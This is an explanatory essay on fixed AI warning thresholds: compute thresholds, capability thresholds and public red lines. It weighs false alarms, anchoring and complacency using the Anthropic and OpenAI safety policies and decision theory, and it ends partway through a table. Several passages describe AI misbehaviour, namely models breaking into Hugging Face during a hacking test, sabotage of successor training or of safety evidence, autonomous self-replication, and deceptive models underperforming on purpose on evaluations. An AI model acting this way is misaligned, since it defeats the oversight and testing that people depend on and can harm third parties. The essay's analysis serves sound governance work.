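# The costs of fixed AI warning thresholds: false alarms, anchoring and complacency

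## What fixed thresholds are for and what critics say they cost

In AI safety and AI policy, a fixed threshold is a line set in advance that should trigger a warning, a safeguard or a halt when it is crossed. AI companies put thresholds in their safety policies, legislators put them in laws, and executives and campaigners propose them in public. AI systems improve gradually, and no single step makes one plainly dangerous, so people who worry about later steps try to decide in advance which ones should count. Critics think thresholds also do harm. If one is crossed and nothing bad happens, the people who set it can lose credibility, and a badly placed threshold can keep everyone's attention on the wrong things.

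Most thresholds are based on a threat model, an account of who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system contributes. For example, someone with a little laboratory training might make a known pathogen because a chatbot gets them past the steps where they would otherwise fail. The threshold marks the amount of help at which that scenario becomes likely enough to act on.

### The forms a threshold takes

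A capability threshold is defined by what an AI system can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets several, including a Critical level for cybersecurity. This level applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, said the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September OpenAI had decided, and its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model it had designated Critical.

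A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model; the European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25.

Companies sometimes finish a model and then withhold it. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as a current case, which the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is a threshold in a looser sense, since the public may not learn of it until a model crosses it.

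A public red line is a publicly announced limit that every developer is asked to respect. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, comes close to one. It proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The suggested measure is perplexity, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal gives no numbers for the thresholds, and the limits would move as safeguards improve, so it is unclear how fixed this line would be.

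Much of the debate concerns two company policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, was first published in September 2023 and sets out the safeguards its models need at each capability level. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The July 2026 version has four thresholds: helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, having enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and automating research in key fields. OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into categories, with levels such as High and Critical. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At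 Critical, it also needs them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way.

### Why draw the line beforehand

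The best argument for a fixed threshold is that when conditions change slowly, people judge each step against the last few, so every step looks small.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people stop remarking on unusual weather. From 2.18 billion tweets sent in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, they selected those that mentioned weather. They estimated how the number of these tweets in a given county and week depended on how far the temperature departed from its 1981–1990 average, both that year and over the previous fifteen. Unusual cold in cold weeks made people tweet more about the weather, but the extra tweets disappeared where the same cold had returned for more than five years running. The decline was even faster for hot and humid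 weeks, though that estimate is rougher. Tweets on all other subjects stayed gloomier in extreme temperatures even after five to ten years of exposure, so people seem to have stopped remarking on the conditions without having adapted to them.

What people treated as normal, on this evidence, was the weather of two to eight years earlier. Moore and colleagues write this as a moving baseline. If $T_y$ is the temperature in year $y$, people compare it with

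$$B_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k\, T_{y-k}$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to one and the years two to four back count for most. Suppose the temperature rises by a steady $r$ degrees a year. The gap between $T_y$ and $B_y$ is then $r$ times the average lag, somewhere between $2r$ and $8r$, and it stays there however long the warming goes on. The gap against a fixed year keeps growing. When Moore and colleagues applied the moving baseline to forty simulations of the 21st century under high emissions, the perceived anomaly stayed only slightly above zero, and about a quarter of years (26%) came out cooler than people would have expected.

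If each AI model is compared with the previous one, the baseline keeps moving, so companies try to set a fixed baseline in their frameworks. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to a novice weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021, and the speed-up of its own research against 2024. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023.

The analogy is imperfect. Tweets record what people find worth mentioning, not necessarily what a safety team or a minister believes, and Moore and colleagues suspect that storms and floods resist normalisation better than average temperatures do. A new AI model has a name and a launch date, so it may be more like a storm than like gradual warming. But launches distort judgement too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing when GPT-4 was new, described people who become much more worried each time a better model appears,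 although they could have predicted that better models would appear. He thinks this is a mistake in probabilistic reasoning. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should expect at most a 50% chance of ever raising that estimate to 2%, and if they already know that the next model will frighten them, they have reason to be frightened now. A threshold is one way to act on this advice, because people decide what a capability would mean while it is still hypothetical, so the decision does not depend on whether its arrival shocks or bores them.

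There is also experimental evidence that a yes/no line gets more attention than a curve. Liu, Snell and colleagues showed people a graph of a fictional town's winters from 1939 to 2019 (*Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, a manuscript published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*). Some saw the average temperature, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the freezing data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures (766 participants after exclusions; a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations). Oddly, they also thought the temperature had changed more than the people who saw the temperatures thought it had. An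 experiment with records from five real lakes gave the same pattern.

The explanation is awkward for anyone who wants to use the result. In a follow-up, 73% of those who saw a lake graph reported a point where the pattern broke, against 56% of those who saw temperatures. No such point existed, because both series changed at a constant rate. Liu and colleagues call this an illusion, and they show that a Bayesian model built to detect breaks is prone to it as well: in temperature data the model puts a slow drift down to ordinary variation, while in yes/no data the same drift looks like a new regime. The line need not even mean much. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with labels for below and above 29 °F, people judged the impact about the same wherever the trend was clear. (Where it was unclear, the more vivid labels did make some difference.)

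Liu and colleagues recommend a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions, which seems reasonable if the aim is to get people to look. But participants saw each graph once, in one sitting, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether yes/no data would also slow habituation over the years. A further worry with AI is that, if a threshold works partly by suggesting a sudden change, people will look for that change after the threshold is crossed and may find that little is different from the week before.

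Publicly committing to thresholds also makes it harder for a company to argue them away when a release is due and a rival is close behind. Anthropic calls this effect a "forcing function" and counts it among the past successes of its policy. OpenAI wants shared thresholds because it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. Neither company is a neutral judge of its own policy, but both describe a real incentive problem.

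### The four charges

The most familiar complaint is that false alarms discredit later warnings. If a company or a group of experts says that crossing a threshold is dangerous, and it is then crossed without visible harm, people may take their next warning less seriously. Psychologists and disaster researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Complacency concerns the danger itself rather than whoever warned of it. When an AI system crosses a threshold and no harm is seen, people may conclude that it is safe to be past the threshold and relax their precautions. Outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time, encourages this. It misleads people most after a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but by chance did not.

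Anchoring is the tendency of later judgements to stay too close to an early figure or description. A threshold set in 2023 reflects the threat its designers had in mind then, perhaps a novice using a chatbot's advice to cause harm with a pathogen. If the serious danger turns out to be a different one, evaluators may keep refining their tests for the novice.

Crowding out happens when listed risks take attention or effort away from unlisted ones. One of OpenAI's five conditions for putting a capability on its main list is that the company can measure it, so dangers that are hard to measure are less likely to be included. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the 2025 version of the framework stopped tracking persuasion. However, OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities for further research, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate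 document about its legal duties, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

These charges concern different situations, which a small table separates.

| | Harm follows | No harm seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold crossed** | The warning came true. | Uneventful crossing. Charges: discredited warnings, complacency. |
| **Threshold not crossed** | A harm that the line missed. Charges: anchoring, crowding out. | All quiet, though a badly placed line looks the same here as a good one. |

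The damage doesn't always appear in the cell where it begins. A warner loses credibility when a threshold is crossed and no harm follows, but the effect comes later, when nobody listens to a sound warning. Anchoring and crowding out can build up for years in the quiet bottom-right cell before a harm reveals them.

An incident's cell also depends on which threshold is used. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats that incident separately from the evidence about Astra, and in July the company had not yet designated any model Critical. The break-in therefore belongs at the bottom left if the threshold is Critical, though it might well belong at the top if the threshold is lower.

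The table also depends on people being able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and often they can't. Holden Karnofsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls it a grey zone when nobody can show convincingly that a risk is low or that it is high. Astra seems to have been in this grey zone for most of August 2026.

### False alarms and mistaken warnings

The top right cell makes it easy to confuse false alarms with mistaken warnings. A warning is a false alarm if no harm follows, and mistaken if the evidence did not support it at the time. An agency might warn whenever the chance of a disaster reaches one in ten. If its estimates are accurate and every case is exactly at that threshold, about nine in ten of its warnings will be false alarms, but none will be mistaken. If the disaster would cost a hundred times as much as the precautions, the agency would be wrong not to warn. A warning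 can also be mistaken without being a false alarm, as when someone predicts a disaster without good evidence and it happens.

AI thresholds add a complication because crossing one should trigger safeguards. If a company declares a model dangerous and restricts access to it, a year might then pass without a catastrophe. The model may never have been able to cause one, it may have been able to but nobody with the skill and the motive got hold of it, or the restrictions may have worked. All three cases belong in the same cell of the table because the observed outcome is the same.

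## Choosing what the threshold measures

People who set a threshold have to turn a threat model into something that can be counted or tested, such as arithmetic operations, completed tasks or changed minds, usually before anyone knows how the danger will arise. Critics call it anchoring when this early view of the danger persists after the reasons for it no longer hold, but the word covers two different problems.

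### Why first figures stick

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. They first spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of the participants, who said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

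In another of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low estimates to students multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting too little. This is closer to AI policy than the wheel experiment is, because the first figure in a policy tends to come from an honest but unfinished calculation.

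Still, both experiments took minutes and asked individuals about a quantity with a known answer. A regulator has years to revise a threshold, a staff and many critics, so the results make it plausible that regulators anchor on an early threshold but don't show that they do.

Institutions can also keep an old threshold without any error of judgement, because changing it means amending a law or policy, redoing tests, and telling companies that the threshold they prepared for has moved. An official may know that a figure is out of date and still decide that replacing it isn't worth the effort. Fresh estimates from people who haven't seen the old figure are the remedy for anchoring, but institutional inertia calls for an easier way to change thresholds.

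It is often hard to tell from outside whether lawmakers reuse a threshold because they are anchored to it or because it is convenient. When California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, it set a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in a federal order that President Trump had revoked that January. The legislators may have been anchored to the old number, or they may have wanted one that companies already knew how to calculate.

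### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

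A threshold on training compute rests on the assumption that risk rises with compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, break this into three correlations: more compute goes with lower loss (the model's error in predicting data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of the three is perfect, so they call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it anyway because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities, and because an outsider such as the company renting out the chips can check it.

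In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that these thresholds were likely to fail. She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. The threshold for biological models already looked misplaced, because xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold and, in her view, such models did not pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. She also objected that two models with equal training compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

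Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with under 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years, and small models often beat much larger ones. This shows that size is a poor guide to ability, but it is weaker evidence about compute, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a great deal of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little.

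Her point about efficiency is harder to answer. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $f$ each year. A capability that took $C_0$ operations at the start then takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{f^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. If the fall is 3-fold a year, what took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. At 6-fold it takes 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. The capability slips under the EU's line after roughly two years at the slower rate and fifteen months at the faster one. A regulator who picked 10^26 because of what models of that size could do would, three years later, be missing models that could do the same things.

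Anthropic's own estimate was close to the slower rate. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from October 2024, the company estimated a 2.8-fold gain a year from better algorithms. It added a further 3-fold for improvements made after the main training run, which it called an informal estimate. If both are right, they multiply to 8.4-fold a year, and a capability that required 10^26 FLOP would require less than 10^25 after about thirteen months.

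A line drawn through training compute also misses whatever a model gains from compute spent while it runs. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for converting this into training compute, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

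$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of training compute} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of run-time compute}$$

On this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute gains the equivalent of 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27. To match one trained with 10^25, it needs about 27 times the usual run-time compute. The 0.7 is a rough middle value, since the research Ord draws on suggests anything from 0.5 to 1. The gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques reach a plateau. However, OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

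Shortly before o1 came out, Heim and Koessler predicted that improvements after the main training run would be unlikely to let a model skip whole generations of scaling. Ord's assessment by early 2025 counts against this prediction. He thought OpenAI's deep research tool might well outperform a system trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically falling below that threshold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, found in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort into further training of a smaller model. A regulator ranking the two models by training compute would have placed the weaker one higher. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again, so the dip may have been temporary.

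Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, to get comparable abilities with much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a way around a compute threshold, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

The number of models above the threshold also keeps growing. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25, and thought there might be a handful more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A compute threshold can therefore leave regulators with more and more models to look at, many of them ordinary by then, while some of the capable ones stay below it.

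### The reply that compute is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler, responding to Hooker by name, think she misunderstands the purpose of compute thresholds, which is to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In their view, capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Other laws already use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes compute thresholds as a simple though imprecise way to pre-select models.

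The AI Act mostly fits this description. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users and the quality of its training data.

This works well for harmless models above the line, which create some work for their developers and the regulator but need not face heavy restrictions. It works less well for dangerous models below the line, because a model that the filter misses never reaches the capability test unless somebody notices it and uses the power to designate it. Greater efficiency and more run-time compute make such misses more likely.

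Governments can also change a threshold after setting it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommended pairing any compute threshold with a mechanism for updating it, and both the US and the EU had one. The US order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure when algorithms or hardware improve, using a delegated act, a kind of secondary rule that doesn't require a new law.

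Neither threshold seems to have changed so far. The US figure was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the order. The EU adopted its first substantive amendment to the AI Act in July 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, continue as planned. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that existing obligations for those models remain. There is no sign that a delegated act had changed the 10^25 figure by December 2026.

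This looks like anchoring, but it isn't clear what the Commission should have done instead. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given capability now takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because they bring small companies and academics within its reach. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should rise if models above it turn out to be less risky than people feared, and that how well society has learned to cope with models of a given ability may also matter. An official could weigh all this and keep the same number without being anchored to it.

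As an alternative, Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This would keep the regulator's workload steady. But a percentile is a moving baseline, which a fixed threshold is supposed to protect against. If every model released in some year were dangerous, a rule for the top 5% would still catch only 5% of them.

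### Autonomous replication

Capability thresholds measure something closer to the danger than compute, but they also depend on someone's idea of what the danger is. Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, included autonomous replication among the dangers to measure. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. A model would reach the policy's third safety level if it succeeded more than half the time on tasks that might be steps towards this and would take an expert two to eight hours.

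The threshold was unusually concrete, but people still disagreed about whether it consisted of the sample tasks listed in the policy. Anthropic later tested its models on different tasks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of having quietly treated the threshold as only an early warning, then withdrew the charge after readers pointed out that the policy's appendix described a type of task and gave the list as an illustration.

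Anthropic replaced it in October 2024 with a threshold for automated AI research. A model could reach the new threshold either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by causing a dramatic speed-up in AI progress. The company defined the speed-up as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, happening in one year. By its own rough estimate, effective training compute had grown 35-fold a year in that period, so the speed-up would equal about a 1,000-fold increase in a single year.

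Replication remained as an example of something that might deserve similar attention. Anthropic also kept the two-to-eight-hour tasks, which it had first chosen for a different danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), they are a checkpoint on the way to automated research, and a model that can't yet do a wide range of them needs no further testing for the research thresholds. The same task length may suit both purposes, since long software tasks are relevant to both, but a reader can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic worked it out again for the new one.

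By February 2026, replication had no threshold of its own. The nearest replacement in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is the sabotage threshold. It concerns a model that stays inside an AI company, where people rely on it and give it access to sensitive systems, and that uses its position to tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The 2023 threshold concerned a model getting out. Testing the model alone can't show whether it has crossed the sabotage threshold, because that also depends on how much access the company has given it. Anthropic therefore heads the column "Capability or usage threshold".

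On the whole, this case is evidence against the idea that a first picture of the danger can't be changed. Anthropic took thirteen months to demote replication and less than two and a half years to remove it as a category. A company can rewrite its own policy far more easily than the EU can amend a law, so the contrast with compute thresholds suggests that the difficulty of changing a threshold matters at least as much as anchoring does. The case doesn't show whether Anthropic was right to move on. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was closer to the 2023 picture of a model getting out than to sabotage from within, though it wasn't self-replication.

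Anthropic also became less willing to specify its tests. In Version 3.0 it says that it can't specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This kind of threshold is less likely to preserve a mistaken view of the danger. But Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

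### Persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would be rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. When OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, it said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Anthropic had also left persuasion out. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said it did not think the capability was understood well enough yet to include in its commitments.

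Researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute have since measured it in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They report the results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in these participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

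| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

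In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI model or a professional canvasser, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

The AI seems to have won by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. This is closer to the fear of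 mass-produced disinformation that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2 than to the idea of an irresistibly eloquent machine.

The effects faded, however. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants in the first three experiments rated the proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

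If OpenAI dropped persuasion because nobody could measure it, the study removes that reason, at least for text conversations between strangers. But OpenAI's conditions for its main list also require that the harm be severe and either sudden or impossible to undo. An average shift of about 14 points that mostly disappears within a year doesn't obviously meet those conditions, and it is much weaker than an ability to convince almost anyone to act against their interests. However, many people talk to chatbots every day, and the study didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations build up. A campaign that can reach voters the week before an election also doesn't need the effects to last.

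Beating the best human persuaders is also a doubtful threshold. Crossing it would draw attention, but the harm depends heavily on how many people a system reaches, how often, and whether its claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure tends to vary far more than persuasiveness, so it can matter more for mass persuasion. A test of a model's skill in a single conversation would not measure exposure.

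### Questions to ask of a proposed measure

Heim and Koessler give five questions for policymakers to answer: which risks they want to counter, which models could pose those risks, which metric corresponds to the relevant features of those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what developers above that value should have to do. The threshold value comes fourth, so someone who starts with 10^25 and looks for a reason afterwards has skipped the first three questions.

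The cases above suggest some more.

- What could make the danger grow while the measure stays the same? For training compute, one answer is run-time compute. Ord suggests a possible repair, which is to keep the 10^26 line and add a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long run times. He concedes that the rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Including run-time compute in the total would be harder still, because the regulator would then have to judge each use of a model instead of the model itself.

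- How could a developer stay on the convenient side of the line without reducing the danger? Hooker noticed that the US order's lower biological threshold covered only models trained primarily on biological data, so a developer could keep that share below half. Capability tests have a similar weakness: Heim and Koessler warn that a company can pick favourable tests, and that a company or a deceptive model can underperform on purpose.

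- Is the measure good enough for what it triggers? Heim and Koessler think a crude measure should trigger only cheap or reversible requirements, such as notifying a regulator or running more tests. Costly and lasting restrictions need a measure that follows the risk more closely.

- What is the comparison? An AI model may beat a random online worker long before it beats a champion debater, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that even the debaters could match one that had to write at their pace. Before choosing an opponent for the test, a setter should be able to say why beating that opponent would be dangerous.

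- Which assumption would have to fail for the number to become useless, and who is checking it? A setter can write this down beside the threshold, for instance that 10^26 FLOP stands for a particular set of abilities as of 2023 and assumes little extra compute at run time. A successor could then test the assumption directly, without having to guess why the number was there.

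## How many false alarms to accept, and what one of them proves

Whoever sets a threshold has to decide what it should measure, and then how likely harm must be before the alarm goes off. A warning system can avoid all false alarms only by not going off until harm is certain. Pointing to a false alarm is therefore a weak criticism of a threshold, unless the critic can say how many false alarms it should have produced. Meteorologists have a simple way to work out that number.

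### The cost-loss rule

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain the method with Aesop's fable. If the villagers run to help the shepherd boy, they lose some working time, worth $C$, whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at home, they lose nothing when there is no wolf and some sheep, worth $L$, when there is one. With a probability $p$ of a wolf, going costs $C$ and staying costs $pL$ on average, so they should go when

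$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Roulston and Smith roughly estimate the costs. Six villagers each lose an hour worth $10, and the wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so $C/L$ is 60/600, or 10%. A call made when the chance of a wolf is exactly 10% will usually be a false alarm, but it is not a mistake. The rule assumes that responding saves all the sheep. If it would save only half of them, $L$ should be the value of that half, and the villagers should wait for a 20% chance.

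Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, gives the example of a village where a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a needless call-out. The threshold is then a 1% chance of attack, so the village should keep responding to alarms unless more than 99 are false for each real one. She thinks people who see real dangers in AI keep quiet because they expect only one chance to raise an alarm, and that this makes for a poor warning system. But she also recognizes that someone who only ever claims a small chance of disaster can excuse any number of failed warnings.

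### Whose cost and whose loss

One reply to Grace is that the shepherd and his neighbours may have different ratios. Suppose everyone loses one unit in a call-out, and that if a wolf comes and nobody responds, the shepherd loses 100 units but the neighbours lose only 10. At a 5% chance of a wolf, the shepherd expects to lose five units by keeping quiet, so he should call. The neighbours expect to lose half a unit by staying in bed, which is less than they would lose by getting up, so they should ignore him. Neither side has made a mistake.

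The problem is worse if the boy can only shout "wolf". The neighbours learn that a shout means about a 5% chance of a wolf, and they stop coming. They then also stay at home on the night when he thinks the chance is 50%, even though they would have wanted to know it was that high.

In other cases the person issuing the warning is the reluctant one. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, drew up two hypothetical tables of losses for rain warnings in Devon, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster who fears embarrassment. The member of the public loses 25 points in precautions after a red warning, whatever the weather, and 100 if heavy rain follows an all-clear. The forecaster loses 70 if hardly any rain follows a red warning. Given the same probabilities of rain, the member of the public should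 get a red warning at the top three of eight forecast levels, but the forecaster never issues one. An automated tool that the UK Met Office used at the time behaved much more like the forecaster, issuing a single red warning in the whole winter of 2013–14. The example shows that fear of embarrassment can be enough to stop a forecaster from ever issuing the highest warning, but because the tables are invented, it doesn't show that real forecasters protect themselves in this way.

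An AI company that sets its own threshold is probably closer to this forecaster than to the shepherd. It loses money when a release is delayed, while outsiders would bear much of the loss if the model did harm, so its $C/L$ is higher than the public's. Even with honest estimates of $p$, it would warn later than the public would like. Campaigners lose little from a delay, so they would tend to warn earlier than the public would like.

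If the warner gives a probability, everyone can compare it with their own ratio, and Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters give only the probability. Bolton and Katok (2018) report in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* that earlier studies found people can make better decisions with a numerical measure of risk than with only a best guess, though still not the best decisions possible. Giving a probability doesn't fully solve the problem for AI, because many precautions are collective. A company either releases a model or holds it back, so somebody has to choose one ratio on everyone's behalf, and they could at least publish it.

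### Why most sound warnings come to nothing

If each warning correctly gives a 5% chance of harm, and the cases are independent, the chance that $n$ warnings in a row are all false alarms is $0.95^n$. That is about 60% for ten warnings and 36% for twenty, so a warner whose estimates are perfectly accurate could easily raise twenty false alarms in a row.

There is also reason to expect many warnings to look overdone before their outcomes are known. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, considers someone who finds a possible threat to human survival plausible and puts perhaps a 10% chance on it being a serious danger by default. If they could learn much more about it, they should expect about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. Estimates for risks that are easy to study therefore tend to fall, while those for risks that are hard to study stay near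 10%. He compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. You can look up the model number of one, and will most likely find that it never pays. The other has no markings, so you should keep playing it.

The same reasoning applied to overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s thought might be catastrophic. Garfinkel thinks someone new to the issue could reasonably have put the chance that it was a major risk at about 10%, although it turned out not to be one. He suspects that people rank misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) above climate change partly because it is much harder to analyse. He doesn't think this makes them irrational. A person can believe they will probably look over-worried in hindsight and still be right to work on the problem now.

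A commenter objected that 10% is far too high a starting point. If 99 out of 100 frightening ideas fall to 1% on inspection and the last one rises to 100%, the average is about 2%, so the commenter would start there. Garfinkel agreed that most proposed risks deserve less than 1% and said he meant only the few most plausible ones. He also points out that his argument has little force for people who think the existing case for catastrophe is nearly decisive.

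This suggests that thresholds for poorly understood capabilities will more often turn out too strict than too lax. If a company later relaxes one, that doesn't mean it was wrong to set it. The same principle applies in Carlsmith's argument about new models, where an estimate of 10% already allows for the nine times in ten that the worry goes away.

### What an uneventful crossing does to a warner's credit

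None of this means that uneventful crossings should leave a warner's reputation untouched. Suppose a warner gives harm a probability $p_w$, a sceptic gives it $p_s$, and an onlooker wants to know whose figure is better. If no harm follows, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds on the warner} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-p_w}{1-p_s}$$

If a warner said 5% and a sceptic said 0.1%, one uneventful crossing multiplies the odds that the warner is right rather than the sceptic by 0.95/0.999, or 0.951. An onlooker's confidence in the warner would fall from 50% to just under 49%. If the warner had said 90%, the multiplier would be about 0.10 and the onlooker's confidence would fall from 50% to 9%. The next table gives the multiplier after several uneventful crossings, against the same sceptic.

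| The warner said | After 1 | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
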